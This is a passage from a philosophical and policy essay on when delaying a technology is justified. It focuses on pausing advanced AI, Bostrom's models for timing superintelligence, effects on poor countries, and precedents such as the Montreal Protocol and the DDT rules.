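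Another rule, *minimax regret*, gives more weight to missed benefits. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding a chemical might save it, but the lake might also recover by itself or die anyway, and the chemical would certainly harm animals that drink there. Suppose the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. Maximin rules out the chemical, because the worst outcome with it is a loss of 17, compared with 12 without it. But if we leave the lake alone when the chemical would have saved it, we end up 7 worse off than we could have been. If we add the chemical and it makes no difference to the lake, we are only 5 worse off. Minimax regret therefore favours adding it. This rule is hard to apply to AI because it requires a number for each outcome, and people disagree enormously about what number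 to give human extinction.

### The reversal test

People may also favour a delay only because they are used to the way things are. Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest a way to check for this in *The Reversal Test*. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Their example is intelligence. Many people oppose a safe treatment that would make everyone cleverer, but hardly any of them would like everyone to be less clever.

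The reversal test has good answers. The burden of changing course may outweigh the benefit, as it might if the United States adopted metric units, or the change may risk something much worse. Bostrom and Ord also accept that the test is less decisive for very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think and that they overlooked one way of answering it.

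A second version of the argument, adapted here to malaria, is for people who appeal to the burdens of change. Suppose a wetter climate brings more mosquitoes to a region, and a new vaccine brings malaria deaths back down to their old level. Years later the climate dries out and deaths start to fall below that level. Nobody would withdraw the vaccine to stop the fall. But if fewer deaths would be better then, they would also be better now, so the region has a reason to introduce the vaccine even if the climate never changes.

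With AI, the test is more awkward for people who want to keep the current pace of development than for those who want a pause. Anyone who opposes both slowing AI down and speeding it up has to explain why companies racing against each other have arrived at the right speed. People who want slower development don't have to explain this, because they think a slower pace would be better.

### Helping later to help more

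A delay can also help the poor if it allows people to do more for them afterwards. Moller (2006) develops this idea for charity in *Should we let people starve*. He assumes that future lives matter as much as present ones, that there will still be people to save in a few decades, and that either invested money grows or saving a life becomes cheaper. A donation invested at 4% a year above inflation more than doubles in twenty years, so if the cost of saving a life stays the same, a donor who could save one person today could save two by waiting. By the same reasoning, the donor might even buy a mansion, live in it for thirty years and then leave it to charity.

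Moller says he wants to explain this argument rather than prove it right. One objection is that the argument seems to recommend waiting forever. He replies that easily preventable deaths may largely disappear within a few centuries, and that a trust set up for the distant future may never help anyone. Saving people now may also make their country more productive, which helps later generations, so the deaths that result from waiting include later ones too. Some people feel that present deaths are more urgent, and he answers that letting one person drown to save two others down the road often seems permissible.

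Moller's assumption about falling costs may not hold, because donors tend to pay for the cheapest rescues first. His argument also applies poorly to most technologies, because they do not grow while they wait, as money in a bank does. A vaccine does not save more children by arriving five years late. A delay is comparable to an investment only if something useful grows in the meantime. For AI, that would have to be knowledge of how to make it safe, so a pause without safety research would have most of the drawbacks of Moller's plan and few of its benefits.

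### Safety before speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written two papers about how to weigh speed against safety, and they appear to disagree. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) takes an impersonal view that counts everyone who might ever live. That number could be vast if people can settle other galaxies. On the paper's most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses the potential for over ten trillion human lives.

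He nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what they could support, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by one in 200 million.

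If the total number of future lives settles the matter, people alive today have almost no protection. Supporters of this view could justify a pause that led to ten million deaths in poor countries by a reduction in risk far too small to measure. They could defend almost any sacrifice the same way, which is a reason to doubt the view.

One critic has argued online that the usual case for delaying AI does not even follow from this view. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the future empty, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own civilisation and have lives as good as ours. For someone who cares equally about the welfare of all minds, that would be a much smaller loss, and the remaining reason for delay would be a preference for the human species. The critic agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but points out that they could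 also gain from faster medical progress.

Nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious or what they would do with the future, and much depends on both. The case for delay does not require certainty that their lives would be worthless. On Bostrom's figures, even with a one-in-ten chance of that, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a million years of delay, unless AI lives had a comparable chance of being better than ours. The critic thinks we have no more reason to expect worthless AI lives than better ones. Someone who rejects this symmetry needs an argument about AI minds, and the critic is right that people who want a delay seldom give one. But they could also simply say that they want their children and grandchildren to survive, which is an ordinary reason, though not a utilitarian one.

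### The 97% result

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the effects on people alive now. He avoids defining *superintelligence* precisely, but uses it to mean roughly AI that is much more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will eventually die, and about 170,000 people do every day.

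Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or provide medicine that keeps them as healthy as a twenty-year-old. At a healthy young adult's yearly risk of death, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that everyone dies, launching now gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if

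*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

So launching superintelligence would raise average life expectancy even if it were very likely to kill everyone. This result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk of killing everyone were below 33%.

The two papers are more consistent than they look. In 2003 Bostrom already wrote that someone who counts only existing people should care more about speed, because those people have to stay alive long enough to benefit. The main difference between the papers is which people count, which also divided the person-affecting and impersonal views on a delayed Green Revolution.

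### How long to wait for safer AI

A real decision-maker could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Bostrom gives a formula for the wait that maximises life expectancy:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of universal death if the launch happened today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows some of its results.

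| Yearly reduction in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting stops being worthwhile at a different point in each row. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, another year of waiting reduces it by about two percentage points once it is down to 19%. But about 2.5% of people die in that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting is about equal to the gain. A long wait is unnecessary when research progresses fast and hardly worthwhile when it progresses very slowly.

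*Discounting* usually favours a longer wait. Someone who values each year of life 3% less than the year before gains much less from living for centuries. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 years now and an expected 40 years about 18, so the highest risk worth accepting to launch now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%. But discounting can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be far better as well as longer, because waiting postpones the better life.

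Risk aversion also favours caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom takes a moderate degree of risk aversion from research in health economics, which lowers the 97% only to about 93%, but many people may be much more cautious than that.

Safety research may also go faster at some times than others. Bostrom expects rapid progress just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system, because they can then study and test the actual system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before general use. If tests can reveal danger, the length of the pause should depend on the results. This plan is reasonable if the developers can keep the system contained while they study it and are willing to stop, but both are large assumptions.

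All these results leave out later generations, and a little concern for them changes the answer considerably. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Under the formula, the best choice is to wait 9 years and launch at a risk of 32%, which gives people an average of about 774 years of life. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of everyone born later could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

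### Why the poor, sick and old might prefer an earlier date

The best delay for one person can differ greatly from the average, depending on how long that person expects to live. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50%, and that research cuts it by a tenth each year. On Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years. Someone who expects to live only another 10 should want to wait about four months, because the chance of dying during a longer wait is too high.

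Bostrom argues that poor people also have less to lose, because their present lives are harder, and more to gain from a world of plenty. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, because they tend to die younger, so their lower average age is not a reason to expect them to favour a later date.

*Prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, strengthens this argument. If the poor, sick and old would gain most from an early launch, giving their gains extra weight makes the best launch date earlier. So a pause that looks sensible to a healthy professional in California could be unfair to a sick farmer in Niger.

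But who counts as worst off depends on the value of a very long life. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that is not much of a benefit. If so, the old have already had most of what matters, and the young have the most to lose from an early launch that goes wrong. Poor countries have many young people, so priority for the worst off could favour a longer wait. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old people often want less extra life only because they are ill or lonely, which better medicine could change. He may be right, but a parent in Niger who wants above all for their child to grow up has good reason to put safety first.

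The model also treats people's yearly risk of death as fixed until the launch, although governments could reduce it now. Many deaths in poor countries are from malaria, diarrhoea and other diseases that existing medicine can prevent or treat. Using that medicine would save lives without putting others at risk. By Bostrom's formula, it would also lengthen the optimal delay, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

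### Whether the benefits would reach poor countries

In the simple model, everyone who survives the launch gets the new medicine. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading countries might benefit more, but leaves that question for other work. It is probably the most important question for poor countries, as the slow spread of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir suggests.

The model is easy to adjust for this. If a poor person who survives has only a 10% chance of getting the life-extending treatment, and otherwise lives another 40 years as before, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance of treatment is 1%, it falls to 25%, and if there is no chance, no risk is worth taking. A rich person who expects to be treated first might therefore rationally accept a risk that a poor person should refuse, which is the reverse of Bostrom's conclusion.

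Even this adjusted model assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. If a few people used superintelligence to gain permanent control over everyone else, the poor could survive the launch and still be worse off than they are today.

On the other hand, a medicine invented by AI might be very cheap to make, and AI could help deliver it. If governments used a five-year pause to shorten the average adoption lag from 15 years to 10, poor countries would get the medicine on the same date as they would have without the pause, and would have faced a smaller danger. Speeding up adoption can help the poor as much as speeding up invention, without adding to the risk of extinction.

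### Consent to a risk of death

Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want. Many care about future generations, and he expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. To launch anyway because it would be good for them would be a kind of paternalism.

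Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He does not ask for everyone's consent, since requiring it would amount to a complete ban. More than four fifths of people live in low- and middle-income countries, so rich countries could not form such a majority alone.

A pause may also affect people without their consent, including patients who would gladly take the risk. But the cases differ for anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it. A company that launches a system that kills people harms them, while one that holds back its own system at most allows people to die of diseases they already had. A government ban is harder to defend this way because it blocks other people's work. Even so, stopping a company from endangering everyone is more like stopping a driver from using leaded petrol than like turning back a shipment of vaccines.

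The lack of consent is worse because the gains would be shared unequally. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Simon Caney argues that rich countries, through their emissions, gamble with the basic rights of people who gain almost nothing from those emissions. Similarly, an AI company's investors would collect much of the profit from a successful launch, while a farmer in Niger would face the same chance of death as the investors.

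### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of 3%

Critics have drawn a disturbing consequence from one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows the risk of universal death to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A machine that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the survivors another 1,400 years each would make average remaining life expectancy 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the current 40. The calculation that supports launching advanced AI at a risk just below 97% therefore also supports switching on the machine, though almost everyone would think that monstrous.

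The gamble may even be worse than the machine, because the 3% of people who survive the machine can have children and rebuild, whereas nobody survives if the gamble fails. Anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to prefer the machine, and anyone who finds the machine abhorrent should be at least as worried about the gamble.

Bostrom does not claim that his models settle what anyone should do, and his 97% figure concerns only life expectancy. If it is wrong to kill people for the benefit of others, it is surely also wrong to impose a 97% chance of death on people who have not agreed to it, even though the gamble gives everyone the same fate while the machine sacrifices most people to benefit a few. Life expectancy therefore cannot be the only thing that matters, but the years people lose by waiting may still count, and at a risk of 1% they could matter a great deal.

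### Andreessen's charge of murder

Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that a death AI could have prevented is "a form of murder" if somebody stopped that AI from existing.

He may be right that slower AI will cost lives, but murder usually means killing someone unlawfully and on purpose. A regulator who slows AI because it might kill people intends to prevent deaths. A laboratory that stops its own research at most allows people to die. The charge is closest to true of a government that bans other people's research, though Barry and Øverland would probably say such a government only enables the deaths.

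Andreessen also treats predicted deaths as if they had been recorded. Chigwedere and colleagues could count the deaths caused by South Africa's delay in providing HIV drugs because the drugs already existed. Nobody can do this for a cure that AI has not yet discovered. And if causing a death by going too slowly is murder, then causing one by going too fast is too. Andreessen therefore cannot conclude that faster is better until he has compared the two risks.

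If preventing people from getting a life-saving technology is murder, then the charge applies, perhaps more naturally than he intended, to companies that use patents to block cheap copies of existing medicines.

### Evidence on AI in low-income countries

Nearly everything in the argument about superintelligence concerns a frontier pause, which would stop the training of more powerful systems but could still let clinics and schools use existing AI. An adoption pause that kept existing tools out of poor countries would need a separate defence, because the fear of human extinction is not about tools such as reading tutors.

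Several trials have measured what such tools can do.

| Trial | What people used | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics in Nairobi, Kenya (2025) | A program that warned clinicians about possible mistakes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Secondary schools in Nigeria (2024) | A chatbot in after-school English lessons, with teachers present | English scores up by 0.23 of a standard deviation |
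| Schools in Ghana (2023) | A mathematics tutor on a phone | Mathematics scores up by about 0.37 of a standard deviation |
| Small businesses in Kenya (2023) | Business advice from a chatbot | No average effect on performance |

Penda Health, which owns the Kenyan clinics, ran the study with OpenAI across nearly 40,000 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found fewer errors among clinicians who had the program, which is good evidence that it improved care. The evidence that it improved patients' health is weak, because the share who later said they did not feel better was 3.8% with the program and 4.3% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

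The effect found in Nigeria would move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile after six weeks, an impressive gain for such a short programme. However, the comparison pupils had no after-school lessons, so part of the gain may have come from extra time with a teacher. Pupils who were already doing well gained most.

The Kenyan businesses show this problem more clearly. With the chatbot, owners who had been doing well before the trial did roughly 15% better, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, possibly because they asked for help with harder problems. In an experiment in Turkish high schools, pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more of the practice problems but scored 17% lower than other pupils in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this.

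These trials used models that developers have since far surpassed, so they may understate what AI can do now. They also took place where people had phones or computers, electricity and an internet connection. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, and World Bank researchers found that these countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to the main AI tools in early 2024. As with household electricity in Kenya, access alone may achieve little if people cannot afford what they need to use it.

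In the near term, poor countries would therefore lose more from an adoption pause that kept these tools out than from a frontier pause. They have hardly begun to use existing AI, and in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, such a backlog of unused technology delays the losses from a stop to invention. A long frontier pause could still cause large losses later, especially if stronger systems would have found treatments for diseases that have none.

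### The pauses people were proposing in late 2026

The proposals of late 2026 mainly concerned the most advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, wanted a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That month, The Next Web reported, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

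Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. Research might move to countries or armies that take less care. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and make progress more sudden when it ends. A short pause could also become permanent, and then poor countries might never get the medicine they had agreed to wait for. He is less worried about a leading company that uses its head start for extra safety work, because its pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are now only a few months apart.

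A carelessly written law to pause frontier development could also stop people from using existing AI. The Sanders and Casar bill covers systems with certain "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence, and an article in Reason argued in November 2026 that it would make today's AI illegal. If that is right, a clinic in Nairobi that relies on an American model could lose it because of a law aimed at superintelligence, which does not yet exist.

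## Setting fair terms for a justified delay

A law against superintelligence could be right even if it deprived clinics in Nairobi of software, but their patients would be giving up its benefits to protect other people as well as themselves. A government that rightly delays a technology can owe something to the people who go without it, just as a hiker who breaks into a cabin in an emergency owes the owner for the window.

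How much people are owed for a delay depends on who was endangering whom. Drivers who lose leaded petrol can't expect much, because their exhaust was harming others. Children who wait longer for protection from malaria because other people want to protect an ecosystem have a much stronger claim, since they have endangered nobody.

### What compensation can repair

If Sri Lanka's rice farmers had received the full value of the harvest they lost to the fertiliser ban, they would have been roughly as well off as without the ban. The philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes payments like this, which give people another way to pursue the same ends, from payments that can only help them pursue different ones. Parents whose child died waiting for a vaccine can spend a payment on another child's schooling, but it can't replace the child they lost. The payment also doesn't compensate the child for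 losing perhaps sixty years of life, because the child isn't alive to receive it.

If a delay may kill people, it is therefore better to spend the money beforehand. Suppose delaying a malaria vaccine adds one in 200 to each child's risk of dying before age five. If the government gives every family bed nets and quick treatment that reduce the risk by the same amount, no child's prospects are worse than they would have been without the delay. Some children whom the vaccine would have saved will still die, while the nets and treatment will save others. On Unruh's view, which judges risks in advance, the government can justify the delay to all these children. But this help counts only if families would not have got it anyway and it reaches the children who are waiting for the vaccine, so a new hospital in the capital would not be enough.

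### Who decides

People who turn down a technology for themselves may lose by it, but they have little cause to complain of anyone else. If a village votes against a power line, the adults who knew what it would bring and voted no may have made a mistake, but nobody has wronged them. Their children and the neighbours who voted for it may have more cause to complain. A majority has a better reason to decide for everyone when a technology can't be limited to the people who want it. Gene-drive mosquitoes can't be released for only half a village, so the village has to make one decision, but each family can decide for itself whether to use a bed net.

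A government can have the authority to decide for its people and still act against their interests. South Africans elected Thabo Mbeki's party by a large majority, and his government's delay in providing HIV drugs probably killed hundreds of thousands of them. They could challenge the delay in court, though the process was slow. Campaigners sued, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make nevirapine available to pregnant women with HIV. People in Burkina Faso, where soldiers have ruled since 2022, had much less chance of challenging the end of the mosquito project.

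When outsiders impose a delay, the people who bear it usually can't vote those outsiders out or sue them. Outsiders therefore need a stronger reason than the country's own government would, and the best one is that the technology would harm people in other countries, who have claims of their own. Advanced AI might do that, so no country can treat building it or stopping it as purely its own affair.

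Developing countries made a similar point at the United Nations in September 2026. According to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report in Dunya News, 128 delegations raised AI that year, up from five in 2022. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users".

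*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements showing that the governments did not all want the same thing. Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. Nigeria's vice-president refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". At a conference in Shanghai that July, a former president of Mongolia had objected to regulating "at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

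Pakistan's condition is the most useful for designing a pause, because other governments can check whether a proposal meets it. A pause would meet the condition if it stopped the training of stronger systems everywhere, including in the countries that wrote the rules, and left existing models available at prices a clinic can afford. It would fail if a few companies could keep using their strongest models themselves while nobody else was allowed to catch up. Even if poor countries' governments had a larger role, ordinary people there might still have no say.

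### Peoples who cannot be asked

Some groups live with almost no contact with outsiders. The campaign group Survival International counted 196 of them in 2025, nearly all in the Amazon. Brazil stopped seeking contact with such groups in 1987, and India forbids anyone to go within about nine kilometres of North Sentinel Island, in the Andamans. These policies withhold all modern technology, including vaccines and antibiotics, from people who have never had a chance to say whether they want it and who cannot be asked without ending their isolation.

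The main reason for the policy is disease. After loggers reached the Nahua of Peru in 1984, infections to which they had no immunity killed about half of them within a few years. Some groups also make it fairly clear that they want to be left alone. The people of North Sentinel have driven off many visitors with arrows, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary who landed there. But they accepted coconuts from an Indian team in 1991, and their attacks on visitors can't be taken as a refusal of antibiotics, which they have presumably never heard of.

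Isolation probably causes deaths too. If children in these groups die at anything like the rate seen among other hunter-gatherers, ordinary medicine could save many in every generation. In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued that governments should plan careful contact, with doctors present, because small isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run and many will meet loggers or miners anyway. Survival International objected that contact has repeatedly been deadly and that these peoples have a right to choose isolation.

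Walker and Hill may be right about groups that are already losing their land. For other groups, the best argument for waiting is that a government can end their isolation at any time but can never restore it. Waiting also leaves a group free to initiate contact itself, as a few people in the Brazilian state of Acre did in 2014, when health workers treated them for flu. The policy is defensible only if the government keeps loggers out and has a medical team ready, because waiting without these protections is neglect.

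This is a poor model for other delays. Health workers can ask people in a Malawian village whether they want a vaccine, and asking doesn't put half the villagers in danger.

### Who is exempt and who pays: the Montreal Protocol

In the 1980s, refrigerators, spray cans and foams contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer that protects people from skin cancer. Rich countries had used most of the CFCs. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, just as people in China and India were beginning to buy refrigerators.

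The agreement let developing countries delay each step by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. According to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*, they needed the time to find money and introduce substitutes. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999 and end it by 2010. Like Shue's protection of subsistence emissions, this put the first cuts on the countries best able to make them.

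From 1991, rich countries also paid into a Multilateral Fund that covers *incremental costs*, meaning the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $500,000 of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $200,000 replacing its old machines anyway. The incremental cost is $300,000. This accounting rule applies the counterfactual comparison, since the factory's owner should end up no worse off than without the agreement.

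According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, the fund had paid out about $3.9 billion by 2025. It had helped 144 countries phase out some 510,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by how much each damages ozone, at roughly $7,600 a tonne. Developing countries have phased out CFCs and several other groups of chemicals. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) found them ahead of schedule on the next group, HCFCs, but criticised the fund for leaving money unspent. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

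The environmental policy institute IGSD (2023) credits the fund with much of this success, but the agreement had other advantages. Substitutes for the chemicals already existed or soon would, so people could keep their refrigerators. Rich countries were protecting their own citizens' skin as well as everyone else's. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so poor countries were not entirely free to refuse.

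Many factories first switched to HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the planet, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, firms that had already converted once can get money to convert again. That seems fair, since they were following the earlier rules.

This kind of fund would be much harder to set up for a pause on frontier AI, because nobody can calculate the incremental cost of going without an undiscovered cure. Rich countries could still pay for poor ones to use existing AI, which is close to what Bangladesh asked for.

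### What happened to DDT

The insecticide DDT kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and spraying a house's inside walls once can work for six months. Critics of environmentalism often say that banning DDT killed millions of people. Seavey (2002) misdescribed the rules in *The DDT Ban Turns 30*, both in blaming a 1972 American ban for millions of deaths and in writing that a new treaty would ban all use of DDT.

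| Measure | What it stopped | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1972 | Nearly all use within the country, by then mostly on cotton | Public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports |
| Stockholm Convention, agreed in 2001 | Farming and other general use in member countries | Use against disease-carrying insects |

EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), the government's own announcement, describes the American exceptions, which allowed American companies to go on selling DDT to countries with malaria. Under the Stockholm Convention's *Annex B*, a country that needs DDT against disease notifies the secretariat, which adds the country to a public register. The country does not have to ask permission, but it must follow the World Health Organization's guidelines and use DDT only where it has no safe, effective and affordable alternative.

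Malaria had begun to return well before any of this. According to an article in Prospect, Sri Lanka cut its cases from millions to 29 in 1964 and stopped spraying. By 1968–69 it had half a million cases. It went back to DDT, but farmers had used so much of it on crops that mosquitoes had become resistant. In 1969, three years before the American ban, the World Health Assembly decided that worldwide eradication was not feasible. The eradication campaign had never extended to sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria was worst.

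African countries also kept using DDT after the treaty. In *Global trends in the production and use of DDT*, van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen (2017) found that its use in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 2001 to 2009 and then fell, largely because mosquitoes in several countries had become resistant.

The claim has some truth. The Ayn Rand Institute's *Reject Environmentalism, Not DDT* argues that aid agencies in effect spread the American ban to countries that depended on them. Prospect quotes a World Health Organization official who confirmed that donors had sometimes insisted on another insecticide even where the government wanted DDT and evidence favoured it. Many countries also banned DDT themselves. Of the 108 that reported to the treaty's secretariat, 73 prohibited its use in public health, though presumably many of these had little malaria. Some people may well have died as a result,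 but nobody has shown that millions did. One campaigner's "malaria clock" counted every malaria death since 1972 as a result of the ban, which assumes that DDT would have prevented them all.

The best-documented loss comes from South Africa's own decision to stop spraying houses with DDT. Two provinces stopped in 1996 because residents disliked it, according to *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues, 2012). A mosquito species that DDT had driven out came back, resistant to the replacement insecticide. In 2000 one of the provinces, KwaZulu-Natal, had 41,786 malaria cases and 340 deaths. The government brought DDT back that year, and by 2010 the province had 380 cases and five deaths. The standard malaria drug had also been failing, and Duffy and Mutabingwa (2005), in *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa*, think a new drug probably contributed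 to the recovery too.

South Africa could correct its mistake in four years because no outsider had to agree. Its experience helped persuade governments to exempt disease control from the treaty.

### When a delay ends

The treaty sets no end date for using DDT against disease, but members must review at least every three years whether countries still need it. Some governments wanted a deadline, but India opposed one set for 2020 (*India opposes 2020 deadline for DDT ban*, Down To Earth, 2013). The review article *DDT* (2025) reports that India, South Africa and Zimbabwe were still using DDT in 2023 and that most alternatives cost more. A 2020 deadline might have encouraged someone to make the alternatives cheaper, but if nobody had, those countries would have lost DDT before they could afford to replace it.

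If a ban has an end date, people who want to keep it have to make their case again when it expires, whereas if an exemption from the ban has one, the people who depend on the exemption have to do so. Some of them can do this much more easily than others. In 2025 governments reopened a two-year-old agreement to eliminate UV-328, a plastics additive, so that the aircraft industry could keep using it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025), but a village clinic would struggle to get the same hearing.

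Fixed dates for ending a ban fail in other ways. The danger may be just as great when the ban expires, particularly if no one has worked to reduce it. Renewal can also become routine. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, and parliament extended it so often that it was still in force twenty years later.

An open-ended ban can continue without anyone having to defend it. In 2010 India's environment minister stopped the release of an insect-resistant aubergine until further studies established its safety, but set no date or method for deciding whether they had. Fifteen years later the moratorium was still in place. Bangladesh let its farmers grow the same kind of aubergine, and in a randomised trial there it raised yields by about half and reduced pesticide use. An open-ended ban on research is even harder to end, because it stops the work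 that might show the technology is safe.

A better arrangement gives the ban an expiry date, states a test for ending it sooner, and requires those who want to renew it to show that the danger remains. The people who bear the delay should help judge the evidence. That judgment needs reliable information, which is often missing even under the DDT treaty. Van den Berg and colleagues found five countries that were apparently using the insecticide but had not recently reported it.

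Payments should continue after the ban ends, because most of the deaths from a delay may come then, as with the water filters. A government can prevent some of those deaths by buying the filters and training people to install them before the ban expires, then paying for faster distribution until the region has caught up.
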